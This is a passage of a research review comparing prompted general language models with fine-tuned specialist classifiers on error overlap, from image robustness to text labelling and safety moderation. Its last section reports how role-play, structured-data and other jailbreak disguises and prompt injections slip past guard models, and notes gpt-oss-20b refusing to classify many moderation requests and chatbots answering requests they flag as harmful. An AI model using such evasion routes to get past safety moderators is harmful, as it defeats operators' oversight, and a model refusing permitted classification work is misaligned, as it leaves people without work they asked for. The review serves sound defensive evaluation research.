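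Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also make a pretrained model less robust. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, fine-tuned models on one of eight variants of ImageNet, such as sketches or cartoons, and tested them on the other seven. CLIP models pretrained on two billion captioned pictures started with the highest average accuracy, but after full fine-tuning they did worse on the other variants than models pretrained on much smaller collections. The loss grew with the amount of pretraining data and did not occur in the models pretrained with labels. For the CLIP models with the most pretraining data, training only the final layer worked best.

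Fine-tuning a broad model into a specialist may remove much of what made its errors different from those of other specialists. A generalist used without fine-tuning keeps that difference and avoids the biases of the task's training set, but it still has the biases of its pretraining data.

### Conditions that are new to one model and familiar to another

Whether a condition is new to a model depends on the model's training data. ImageNet-C, a robustness test, adds blur, noise and similar damage to ImageNet's pictures, and models such as CLIP do much better on it than specialists trained only on ImageNet. But *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that pictures with the same kinds of damage are easy to find in LAION, a very large collection of web pictures used for pretraining. CLIP may do well partly because it has seen blurred pictures before.

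One benchmark uses six specially designed distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds a picture from small tiles made from other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. Researchers tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C, and the gaps between models were much larger. The distorted pictures still contained useful information, since fine-tuning on them improved one large model from 45% to 81% on the mosaics and from 25% to 67% on the stickers.

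Exposure cannot fully explain robustness, however. On the new distortions, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers. Most of the models were specialists, either fine-tuned on ImageNet or trained only on it. The study shows that familiarity with a distortion can look like robustness, but it does not measure how often generalists and specialists fail on the same distorted pictures.

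If blurred images were common in the generalist's training data but absent from the specialist's, the generalist can correct some of the specialist's errors on them. This is useful even if the generalist is only familiar with blur and not truly robust. The benefit disappears on distortions absent from both training sets.

### Misleading cues that generalists rely on

A model pretrained on broad web data can still rely on misleading cues, because web images have regularities too. For example, ducks are usually shown on water, and people with umbrellas are usually shown in the rain.

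Waterbirds, a dataset made to study this problem, mostly shows waterbirds against water and land birds against land. A specialist trained on it can learn to classify birds by the background. CLIP tends to make the same mistake without being trained on Waterbirds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of the same birds on land. Its accuracy on land birds fell from 99.1% on land to 90.5% on water. Training two models on different data will not make their errors differ if both datasets contain the same misleading association.

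The evidence from natural photographs is less clear. CounterAnimal contains pictures of 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual surroundings, and CLIP models do significantly worse on the unusual ones, according to *SwordBench* (2026). Two papers dispute that the background explains the drop. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that the harder pictures can differ in other ways, such as the flamingos' poses, and that some errors are confusions between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also concludes that background cues alone can't explain the gaps. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Waterbirds result, because the birds are the same on both backgrounds.

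Newer generalists, which answer questions about pictures in words, can also be misled. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue, such as answering "rainy" because of an umbrella in visible sunshine. To check each cue, the researchers generated pictures with and without it, and kept the cue only if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cues.

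All 15 models tested did worse on the 124 original questions than random guessing, which would score 40.7%. The best model scored 37.9%. GPT-4o's low score means little because the questions came from its errors, but the other models' scores are informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no part in the selection, answered 79% of ordinary questions correctly. If its errors were independent of GPT-4o's, it should have done about as well on the questions GPT-4o had missed, but it answered only 27% of them correctly.

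Part of that gap must come from difficulty, since questions that one good model misses are harder on average. But difficulty alone would lower scores only towards chance, not below it. Scores below chance mean that something led the models to wrong answers, and the generated pictures are evidence that the cue was a cause. Wrong reference answers could also produce such scores, although the human review should have removed many of them.

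Warning the models to look for misleading features helped somewhat, with GPT-4o improving from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning helped more. After Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on generated pictures for some of the cues, its accuracy on questions with other cues rose from 35% to 78%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. The cues usually point to the right answer, so a model that learns to rely on them less gets some easy questions wrong.

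Two benchmarks from 2026 test how models use the cue that generalists learn best, the normal appearance of things. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models on counting features in ordinary pictures and in altered ones where the usual number was wrong. For a picture of a dog with five legs, a model that relied on how dogs normally look would answer "four". Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In open-ended answers about altered pictures, the models gave the usual number 39.3% of the time, which accounted for roughly three-quarters of their errors. Larger models in the same family generally did better, but two closed commercial models did worse than the best open one.

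*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar fall on its own altered pictures, from 78.3% to 46.7% for GPT-5 and from 70.7% to 46.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Seven of the eight models tested did better when shown the original picture next to the altered one, but they recovered only part of the loss. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both benchmarks, so these figures are not current error rates.

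Generalists from different companies can share these failures because they have learned the same facts about the world. If two models have both learned that four legs is the usual number, they will both answer "four", so a second generalist adds little on this kind of picture. A specialist trained only on ordinary pictures could learn the usual numbers too, since they are always correct in its training data. It would fail on different pictures only if its training data included cases where the usual answer is wrong.

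### One model with and without labels

The cleanest comparison between a generalist and a specialist uses the same pretrained model for both and changes only how it learns the categories. *From What to How* (2025) did this with several versions of CLIP. The researchers made each version a generalist by giving it category names or longer descriptions, and a specialist by training a linear classifier on its features. They tested both on more than 220 cases in which CLIP's internal features responded strongly to the wrong thing.

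The prompted version was better at resisting misleading visual cues, but did significantly worse when a picture contained written text or when a category name was ambiguous, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Labelled examples show a classifier which kind of crane the category covers, but they can also lead it to associate certain backgrounds with certain categories.

Generalists that answer in words can also fail by naming a category that is not on the list, which an ordinary specialist cannot do. Kisel and colleagues gave their models all 1,000 ImageNet categories and told them to choose one. GPT-4o gave an answer outside the list for 5.3% of the pictures, and LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, did so for 26.8%. These answers were more common where the original label was wrong, so some of them may have described the picture better than any category on the list. Matching each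 of these answers to the nearest category raised accuracy on the original labels by 1 point for GPT-4o and about 9 for LLaVA-OneVision. Errors like these would make a generalist and a specialist look more different than they are, and an evaluator can remove many of them without changing either model.

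## Prompted definitions and learned category boundaries in text classification

Prompted CLIP had trouble with "crane" because the name alone didn't specify which meaning the category used. Many labels in text classification cause the same problem. Words such as "toxic", "uncivil" and "threat" have broad everyday meanings, and each dataset defines them more narrowly. A generalist starts from the meanings it learned in pretraining, while a specialist learns the annotators' category boundaries, but only as well as their examples show them. The two should therefore make different mistakes, and a few studies have counted how many they share.

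### Where each model gets its boundary

Suppose annotators label politicians' tweets as uncivil if they contain personal insults, but as civil if they only criticise a policy harshly. A generalist prompted to identify uncivil tweets may flag "This bill is a disgrace", because many people would call that uncivil. A specialist trained on similar tweets labelled civil is more likely to classify this one as civil.

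*Best of Both Worlds* (2026) samples 100 texts that a trained RoBERTa classified correctly but that GPT-3.5, a generalist much older than current models, got wrong when prompted with a few examples. It attributes 42 of these errors to how finely the categories divided the subject. For example, GPT-3.5 filed a comment about information on working hours under "Communicate", while the annotators had filed it under "Shifts". Another 35 texts were very short or required domain knowledge, such as "Snack", which belonged under "Benefits". The other 23 mentioned one category but belonged to another. For instance, GPT-3.5 filed "Train on the equipment" under "Equipment", although it was about staff development. The sample includes only texts that RoBERTa got right, so it can't show how often the generalist would have corrected RoBERTa.

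A written definition helps a generalist find the right boundary less than one might expect. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by swapping the definitions of categories. In a dataset of protest reports, for instance, the label "rally" might come with the definition of a march. A model that follows the written definitions should then label a march "rally".

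Mistral-7B, a small open model, rarely followed the swapped definitions. It gave the label that matched them for 10.8% of news reports on protests, 12.9% of reports on political violence and 3.2% of sentences from party manifestos. It gave the dataset's original label for 55.8%, 20.9% and 30.3% of these texts, in the same order, and most of its other answers were labels that matched neither. In a smaller test, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters followed the swapped definitions more often than Mistral-7B on the protest and political violence reports, but it still gave the original labels more often than the swapped ones on all three datasets.

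After fine-tuning on each dataset's labelled examples, Mistral and a small Llama model repeated the test and gave the original label more often in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. The rate at which they followed the swapped definitions rose reliably in only one combination, by 2 points. Architecture and size stayed the same, so training on the labels caused the change. Because the swaps left the content of each category intact, the experiment shows which name a model attaches to a familiar category. It does not show how well a model can learn a new boundary between two categories.

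In content moderation, definitions affect how much a model flags more than which of its errors it corrects. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine language models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, and compared each explanation with the definitions behind six datasets. On the same dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.41). Adding definitions or examples to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given just the name of the task, and 20.8% of the errors for which they had reported more than 90% confidence.

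Yet definitions did change what the models flagged. Given a narrow definition of hate speech from another dataset, the models flagged too little, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Broad definitions made them flag too much, by 9 to 13 points. Their reported confidence hardly changed, so it did not reveal that the definition was the wrong one. If several general pretrained models start with a similar concept of toxicity, a carefully written policy may therefore leave many of their shared errors uncorrected.

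Labelled examples in the prompt can change a generalist's answers much more. When Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral the 20 most similar labelled reports along with each report on political violence, its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, rose from 0.55 to 0.77. Copying the most common label among those 20 reports achieved 93% of that improvement. A generalist prompted this way gets much of its category boundary from the annotators' labels, as a specialist does. Its errors may therefore become more like a specialist's, though the study did not measure this.

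A specialist's dependence on examples becomes a weakness when a category is rare. For a text x and two categories c and c′, a classifier that estimates probabilities well follows Bayes' rule:

$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c)}{P(x\mid c')}+\log\frac{P(c)}{P(c')}.$$

The last term compares how common the two categories are in the training data. If c is ten times rarer than c′, a text has to be more than ten times as typical of c as of c′ before the classifier will choose c. Having few examples also makes it harder to learn what is typical of c. A prompted model has not learned this dataset's frequencies, so it doesn't have the same bias against c.

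### Five prompted models and one trained model

Joan Timoneda and Sebastián Vallejo Vera made the most detailed count of shared errors in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*. They used three datasets with human labels: tweets by members of Congress, labeled civil or uncivil; articles, labeled by whether they convey a political threat; and campaign advertisements, labeled negative, positive or contrasting. For each dataset, they compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa with the five most successful combinations of decoder and prompt, drawing on Gemma, Llama, Mistral and two versions of GPT-5.5. To keep RoBERTa from classifying texts it had trained on, they trained it ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the texts for it to classify.

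RoBERTa shared more errors with the prompted decoders than expected by chance, but far fewer than the decoders shared with one another. On the tweets, the average error overlap was 0.52 between two decoders and 0.24 between a decoder and RoBERTa. On the articles, the figures were 0.63 and 0.27. If the errors were independent, the overlap would have been about 0.13 on the tweets and 0.12 on the articles.

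Two independent models would have an overlap of 0.13 if each got about 23% of items wrong. If every model had that error rate on the tweets, an overlap of 0.52 would correspond to a φ of about 0.59, and an overlap of 0.24 to a φ of about 0.20.

All five decoders misclassified the same 298 tweets, or 10.3% of the total. RoBERTa classified 182 of these correctly, leaving 116 that all six models got wrong. A model with a 23% error rate and independent errors would have classified about 230 of the 298 correctly, so these tweets also seem to have been harder than average for RoBERTa. On the advertisements, where all the models did fairly well, RoBERTa correctly classified fewer of the texts that the decoders all got wrong.

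RoBERTa corrected many of the decoders' shared errors in one category but almost none in another. All five decoders missed 40% of the articles in the "yes" category, and RoBERTa classified more than half of those correctly. In the "unclear" category, the decoders all missed the same 44 articles, and RoBERTa classified only one of them correctly. A shortage of training examples may not fully explain RoBERTa's poor result on "unclear", because it did well on positive advertisements, which were also rare. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest that "unclear" has blurred boundaries. The decoders often confused it with "yes", which suggests a problem with the annotators' rules that neither kind of model could solve.

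The decoders' errors on the tweets also skewed against Republicans. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used each model's labels to estimate whether Republicans or Democrats tweeted more uncivilly, controlling for chamber and gender. All ten combinations of decoder and prompt rated Republicans as more uncivil, eight of them significantly. By the human labels, Democrats were more uncivil, and RoBERTa's labels gave almost the same estimate. The decoders may share a concept of incivility that differs from the annotators' in ways related to party. But a specialist isn't always closer to the human labels. On the articles, the best decoder estimated how threats changed over time more accurately than RoBERTa did.

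The reason RoBERTa's errors differed is less clear. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera think the decoders have similar boundaries because they were trained on similar data, while RoBERTa learned its boundaries more from the labelled examples. The experiments with swapped definitions fit this explanation. But the models also differed in architecture, size and pretraining data, and the comparison did not control for accuracy, since RoBERTa was the most accurate model on the tweets.

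The design leaves out two useful comparisons. It has only one specialist, so it can't show whether two specialists would share as many errors as two generalists do. It also has no decoder fine-tuned on the labels, though the authors recommend training one as part of their general procedure. If such a decoder made errors like RoBERTa's, the labels would be the likely cause. If its errors stayed close to those of the prompted decoders, the more likely cause would be architecture, size or pretraining.

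Repeated models do not explain the decoders' high overlap. The five decoders used on the articles are all different models, and they overlap even more than the five used on the tweets, which include Mistral twice with different prompts.

On some of the 182 tweets, RoBERTa may also have repeated a consistent mistake by the annotators, or the decoders may have applied a different but reasonable standard.

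### Why a majority vote would lose the corrected cases

RoBERTa's correct answers on those 182 tweets would make no difference in a simple vote, because each tweet would get five wrong votes and one right one. Giving RoBERTa more weight would change the result only if its vote counted for more than the other five together, and then it would decide every case by itself.

In the "yes" category, the vote would miss at least 40% of the articles, compared with 26% for RoBERTa alone. All five decoders get that 40% wrong, and with so few categories, several of them must agree on the same wrong label. Adding more decoders of the same kind would not help, since they would probably repeat many of the same errors.

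Sending disagreements to a person would work better. A reviewer who checked every tweet on which RoBERTa disagreed with all five decoders would see the 182 that only RoBERTa got right, as well as those that only RoBERTa got wrong. The reviewer would still miss the 116 tweets that all six models got wrong, because the models agree on them.

### Generalists with equal accuracy

A fair baseline requires pairs of general models that are equally accurate. *FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) provides some. It tested 44 language models on 483 passages from the annual reports of American companies. Each model chose which of 11 accounting relationships a passage described, such as the one between tax and a company's assets. Three accounting experts had decided which answers were acceptable. None of the models had been trained on the task.

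Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which come from different companies, both scored 92.8% and shared 27 of the 43 errors that at least one of them made (63%). Two versions of Qwen, which both scored 84.1%, had about the same overlap, with 60 of 94 errors shared (64%). If the errors were independent, the overlap would have been below 10% for either pair.

Only two passages produced errors in all 44 models, but this doesn't mean that most passages were easy, because some of the weakest models performed near or below chance and could have got some passages right by guessing. Mehra and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the shared errors come from training data, model behaviour or ambiguous passages. The study tested no specialist, so it offers a reference point only for pairs of generalists. Their overlaps of about 0.6 are similar to those of the prompted decoders on tweets and articles,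 even though the tasks are very different.

Low overlap can also occur between two generalists. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) compared three large language models with mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on 500 French and 500 Japanese product reviews. The error overlap between mDeBERTa and each language model was about 24%. mDeBERTa had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but not on sentiment labels. The researchers used it to test whether "The sentiment is positive" followed from a review. Training on the task's labels therefore cannot explain why its errors differed from those of the language models.

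Differences in accuracy explain much of the low figure. The language models classified 95.4–96.8% of the reviews correctly, while mDeBERTa classified 92.2% correctly in French and 88.4% in Japanese. The table shows mDeBERTa's overlap with Gemini, the most accurate of the three language models, alongside the overlaps of the closely matched pairs in FinGREAT.

| Models compared | Errors by each | Shared errors | Overlap | If independent | Highest possible |
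|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 35 and 35 of 483 | 27 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B | 77 and 77 of 483 | 60 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 12B | 77 and 81 of 483 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and mDeBERTa | 35 and 97 of 1,000 | about 25 | about 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

mDeBERTa made nearly three times as many errors as Gemini, which limits their overlap to 0.36. The *oracle accuracy* of the four models, the share of reviews that at least one of them got right, points the same way. It was 98.0% in both languages, so all four models failed on 20 of the 1,000 reviews. At least 20 of Gemini's 35 errors were therefore also errors by mDeBERTa, whereas independence predicts three or four.

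Rajiv and colleagues interpret the low overlap as a sign that the models complement each other. But the benefit is mostly one-way, since the language models can correct many of mDeBERTa's errors, while mDeBERTa can correct fewer than half of Gemini's. The oracle gets only 6 more French reviews and 9 more Japanese reviews right than the best single model, and some of those corrections may come from the other language models. A real system would gain less because it would have to predict which model is right.

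The models still made different kinds of errors. In French, the language models misclassified 6–8% of positive reviews but less than 1% of negative ones. Most of the misclassified positive reviews contained words such as "mais" (but) or "problème". In Japanese, mDeBERTa misclassified 39 negative reviews, nearly all of which expressed criticism indirectly or began with praise. Each language model classified 82–85% of those 39 correctly. The language models misclassified only 6 to 8 negative Japanese reviews each, and mDeBERTa also misclassified nearly all of these.

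Unequal accuracy is unlikely to explain why RoBERTa's errors on the tweets overlap so little with the decoders' errors. It would limit the overlap to 0.24 only if the decoders made about four times as many errors as RoBERTa, and the reported results do not suggest so large a gap.

### Mixed groups that gained little

Different errors are useful only if a system can combine the models' answers well. In grammatical error correction, where a program rewrites sentences by language learners, combining models has recently added almost nothing. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on corrected essays, and it scored 0.660 on a measure that rewards accurate corrections more than complete ones. Combining it with two older specialists, GECToR, which labels the edits a sentence needs, and T5, which rewrites the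 whole sentence, raised the score to 0.665, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

They also combined two specialists, fine-tuned GPT-4o and a fine-tuned Llama model, with a generalist, DeepSeek-V3, which had only a prompt. This group scored between 0.625 and 0.662, depending on how the researchers settled three-way disagreements. None of the groups significantly beat fine-tuned GPT-4o alone on either of two test sets.

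Labib and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of modern language models. Across 54 types of grammatical error, the success rates of fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama had a rank correlation of 0.947. Both did well on spelling and articles, for example, and poorly on choosing the right noun. But the study did not count how often both models failed on the same sentence. The correlation is also between two specialists, so it does not show how a specialist's errors compare with a generalist's.

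Another possible explanation is that the models were not equally accurate. GECToR scored 0.563, T5 0.586 and the prompted DeepSeek 0.493, all well below fine-tuned GPT-4o. When two weaker models make the same bad correction, they can outvote the strongest one. An earlier combination of seven fine-tuned systems with much closer individual scores reached 0.629, compared with 0.586 for its best member. Combining models can therefore work in this task when no member is far ahead of the others.

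The benchmark's scoring may also hide some gains, because it accepts only certain corrections and a learner's sentence often has several good ones. Where fine-tuned GPT-4o's edits differed from the benchmark's, two language models judged 74% of them to be as good or better, with people settling the models' disagreements. A group of models can't improve on an answer that was already right, even if the benchmark marked it wrong.

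*Ace-CEFR* (2025) reports a small gain from combining a BERT model and a larger language model by weighting them rather than by voting. The task was to rate how difficult short texts are for language learners, and the researchers set the weights using 100 examples. On 355 other texts, the average squared error fell from 0.36 for BERT alone to 0.33 for the pair. The researchers concluded that the gain was probably too small to justify the added complexity in a working product.

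## Prompted language models and trained guard models as safety classifiers

Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers in BELLS-O, the widest recent comparison of general and specialist systems for safety moderation. The systems included guard models, specialist detectors of attacks on chatbots, and general language models given a short instruction.

### What each moderator receives and returns

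A guard model takes a user's request, alone or with a chatbot's response, and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". A guard may cover only a few kinds of harm. ShieldGemma's policy covers four, and Hu found that its 9-billion-parameter version missed half of the harmful items on six benchmarks. In BELLS-O, a smaller version of ShieldGemma caught 52% of the requests about physical harm but none of those about hacking or invading someone's privacy.

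The share of harmful requests a classifier catches also depends on its threshold for calling a request harmful. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from the developers of the Qwen language models, has a third label, "controversial". Its 8-billion-parameter version caught 94.9% of harmful requests when Waibl and colleagues counted that label as harmful, and would have caught 82.3% if they had not.

BELLS-O gave every generalist the same instruction, to answer 1 if the message was harmful and 0 if it was benign. Waibl and colleagues chose this wording after trying longer ones on four models. A policy-style instruction lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 93.9% to 86.1% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 74.5% to 84.5%. Adding the benchmark's own list of harm categories brought GPT-5.2 back up to only 89.8% and did not improve Claude's accuracy further. The Claude scores on content moderation are therefore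 lower than they would be with a better prompt.

A generalist may also give no verdict. The small open model gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict for 19.7% of the requests, mostly because it refused to answer. The published rates exclude these cases, but an operator would need a rule for handling them.

Some providers run their own safety filters around a generalist model. Anthropic's API can stop a reply based on a separate classifier's output, and Waibl and colleagues counted such stops as "harmful" verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 14.4% of harmless requests phrased like attacks, but the rate would have been 3.5% without these stops. The score of a generalist used through an API may therefore include the errors of a specialist filter.

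### Equal detection of openly harmful messages

The main test set has 1,100 harmful requests in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. Two of the researchers approved every request and left out borderline cases. A second set pairs 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless requests with chatbot responses, and the moderator classifies the response.

| System | Kind | Harmful requests caught | False alarms on requests | Harmful responses caught | False alarms on responses |
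|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialist | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Specialist | 92.9% | 0.3% | 94.3% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Generalist | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 3B | Generalist | 92.9% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Generalist | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% |

Among the systems with the highest detection rates, no difference between a specialist and a generalist was statistically significant, but this doesn't prove they are equal. Qwen3Guard led gpt-oss-120b on requests by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.1 to 3.0), and this difference wasn't significant only because the threshold was made stricter to account for ten comparisons.

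The differences within each kind were much larger. Specialists caught between 18% and 95% of harmful requests, and generalists between 62% and 94%. The specialists' clearest advantage was speed, with the median specialist about five times as fast as the median generalist.

Models with similar totals can also have different weak spots. GPT-5.2 caught at least 93% of the requests about hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy, but only 64% of the hate speech and 67% of the requests about self-harm. Qwen3Guard caught 85% of the hate speech and 91% of the requests about self-harm.

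### Which harmful messages both kinds miss

Waibl and colleagues ran significance tests on every pair among the five systems with the highest detection rates, and they report how many harmful messages only one system in each pair caught. They do not report how many both systems missed, but this can be calculated by subtraction.

Of the 1,100 harmful requests, Qwen3Guard missed 56 and the generalist gpt-oss-120b missed 73. They had 33 misses in common, compared with about 4 expected if their misses were independent. Only Qwen3Guard missed another 23, and only gpt-oss-120b missed another 40. The error overlap is 33/(33 + 23 + 40), or 0.34, and φ is 0.49 out of a possible 0.87.

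Uneven difficulty between categories explains little of this excess. Both models did worst on hate speech and on a category that covers cheating, plagiarism and spam. But if their misses were independent within each category, the models would still share only about 7 of them.

The same calculation works for the other pairs:

| Pair | Overlap on requests | Overlap on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 0.49–0.55 (3 pairs) | 0.56 (1 pair) |
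| A specialist and a generalist | 0.26–0.47 (6 pairs) | 0.19–0.34 (6 pairs) |
| Two generalists | 0.18 (1 pair) | 0.11–0.38 (3 pairs) |
| Any pair, if independent | 0.03–0.04 | 0.02–0.03 |

This provides the baseline missing from the comparison of RoBERTa with prompted decoders. On these messages, a specialist and a generalist shared fewer misses than two specialists did, but still far more than expected by chance. Each overlap is uncertain by about ±0.1 because each system missed fewer than 80 messages.

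The overlap in failures also depended on which generalists were compared, and two generalists did not always share more failures than a generalist and a specialist. Of all the pairs, gpt-oss-120b and Ministral 3B, both generalists, shared the fewest missed requests, with 23 in common. On responses, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b had an overlap of 0.38, higher than either had with any specialist, but neither had an overlap above 0.12 with Ministral.

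A shared base model doesn't fully explain the specialists' high overlap. Qwen3Guard missed 44 of the same requests as PolyGuard-Qwen, whose name suggests a Qwen base, but 47 of the same requests as Granite Guardian, which comes from IBM. Similar training data or safety policies could explain the overlap, but the test does not separate these causes.

Some shared misses may also be disagreements about policy. For example, the benchmark counts a question about how to avoid being recognised at a group sex event as harmful, but some operators would allow it.

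### Form against intent

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that tries to get past a chatbot's safety training, for instance by presenting a harmful request as part of a role-play. To test jailbreak detection, Waibl and colleagues rewrote 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests using several kinds of disguise, and added three other collections. Disguised harmless requests still counted as harmless.

Generalists raised fewer false alarms on harmless requests phrased like attacks, with a median rate of 14.2% compared with 50.4% for specialists. Lakera Guard, a commercial specialist, caught the most jailbreaks (95.3%) but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.2, a generalist, caught 90.5% of the jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests.

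Waibl and colleagues conclude that specialists respond to the form of an attack, while generalists respond to the intent behind the request. Their results for individual disguises test this directly, because a detector that responded only to form would flag harmful and harmless requests in the same disguise at the same rate. The table shows the rates for role-plays and similar invented scenarios.

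| System | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| PIGuard | 91.3% | 94.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 68.9% | 62.0% |
| LLM Guard | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| Median of 14 generalists | 85.9% | 16.8% |

Whether the underlying request was harmful made almost no difference for these specialists. When harmful requests were written in ordinary language and placed among harmless questions, three of the five specialists each caught less than 7% of them, while the median generalist caught about 90%.

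The form of a request also affects generalists. When requests were hidden inside structured data, the median generalist flagged 96.2% of the harmful ones but also 43.5% of the harmless ones. Flagging such a wrapper is not unreasonable, since it can include an order to ignore all safety rules. But GPT-5-mini flagged 92.9% of the harmful requests and only 1% of the harmless ones.

The specialists in this test were all dedicated attack detectors. Waibl and colleagues ran each specialist only on its main purpose, so they did not include Qwen3Guard or the other content guards. The median of 50.4% therefore does not measure how often a content guard would flag a disguised harmless request.

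The results for *prompt injection* seem at first to contradict the preference for generalists. A prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. On two collections of such texts, the specialist Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a false-alarm rate of 14.4%, and PIGuard, another specialist, caught 92.1% with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. The best generalist caught 69.2%.

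The labels explain much of this reversal. In the jailbreak test, an item counts as positive if the underlying request is harmful. In the injection test, it counts as positive if the text is an attack, even if the attacker wants something trivial, such as a poem. But the generalists were still prompted to judge harm. Each kind of model did better when the labels matched what it was judging.

The difference between the two injection collections supports this explanation. In one, many of the attacks request little that is harmful, and no generalist caught more than 50% of the collection, compared with 85.2% for PIGuard. In the other, GPT-5.2 caught 96.0% and PIGuard 99.0%. Instructing the generalists to check for injection might close much of the gap, but Waibl and colleagues did not try this.

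The injection result therefore fits the claim that these specialist models react to form, but it also shows that reacting to form can be correct. An attack detector and a general model prompted to detect harm can fail on different inputs because they perform different tasks. Their accuracy on a single benchmark then depends heavily on whether its labels mark attacks or harm.

One class of disguised input was hard for both specialists and generalists. Of 19 systems, 17 caught less than half of the harmful prompts in this class, and the two that caught more also flagged most harmless requests disguised the same way. The median specialist caught 43% and the median generalist 10%. If two systems with those rates were combined, at least 47% of the harmful prompts would still get past both, however different their methods are.

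Newer or larger general models mostly flagged fewer harmless prompts without catching more jailbreaks. For example, GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts, down from 15.9% for GPT-5.2, but the share of jailbreaks it caught also fell, from 90.5% to 86.4%.

### When a related model writes the test

In the first run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B detected about 97% of the harmful requests, well ahead of every other system. An uncensored model derived from another Mistral model had written 380 of the 1,100 requests, and Waibl and colleagues suspected that its writing had statistical regularities that a related model could pick up.

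An unrelated older model paraphrased the 380 requests to remove these traces. Ministral's detection rate fell to about 94%, with roughly 30 more misses, and no other system's score changed much. If paraphrasing had simply made the requests harder, the other scores should have fallen as well.

This effect could also distort a measurement of shared misses. A model helped by the test's writing style would catch messages that others miss, so its errors would look more independent than they are. Ministral had some of the lowest overlaps, particularly on responses, which all came from the Mistral-derived model. Waibl and colleagues also paraphrased the responses, but had no human-written ones to check whether the paraphrasing had worked.

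Claude Haiku 4.5 helped to select the generated requests, and the researchers could not rule out that this had favoured prompts that Claude models find easy. Haiku caught 77% of the generated harmful requests, compared with 58% of the other harmful requests. The gap was 12 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and less than 5 for most systems.

### The earlier claim that generalists win

A year earlier, in the same line of research, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) had found more simply that all six generalists it tested outperformed all five systems sold or released as specialised supervisors. On a score combining detection rates and false alarms, GPT-4 came first with 0.926. The weakest generalist, Mistral Large, scored 0.825, narrowly ahead of the best specialised system, NVIDIA's NeMo, at 0.820. The title refers to the view that general methods with more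 computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

Much of the difference from BELLS-O comes from the choice of specialists. Several of the five were attack detectors, but the test also included undisguised harmful requests. LLM Guard caught 79.9% of the disguised requests but 0.2% of the undisguised ones, as one would expect from a system that looks for signs of an attack. NeMo was GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt, so it was a generalist by the definition used here.

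The 2026 benchmark added content guards such as Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and PolyGuard, which matched the leading generalists on openly harmful messages. Llama Guard 4 trailed the generalists, as it had in 2025, and caught only 70.4% of the harmful requests. The earlier conclusion is better supported for jailbreaks, where the generalists again had high detection rates and fewer false alarms.

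The labels may have favored GPT-4 in 2025, because GPT-4 did the initial classification of the prompts. Human experts then reviewed the borderline and harmful prompts, and the researchers kept a separate evaluation set to limit any bias toward GPT-4.

Mariaccia and colleagues also found that a model used as a chatbot can answer requests that it classifies as harmful when used as a moderator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. These models are now old, but the result shows that a second call to the same model can catch requests that the first call would have answered.

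### False alarms, misses and confidence on identical items

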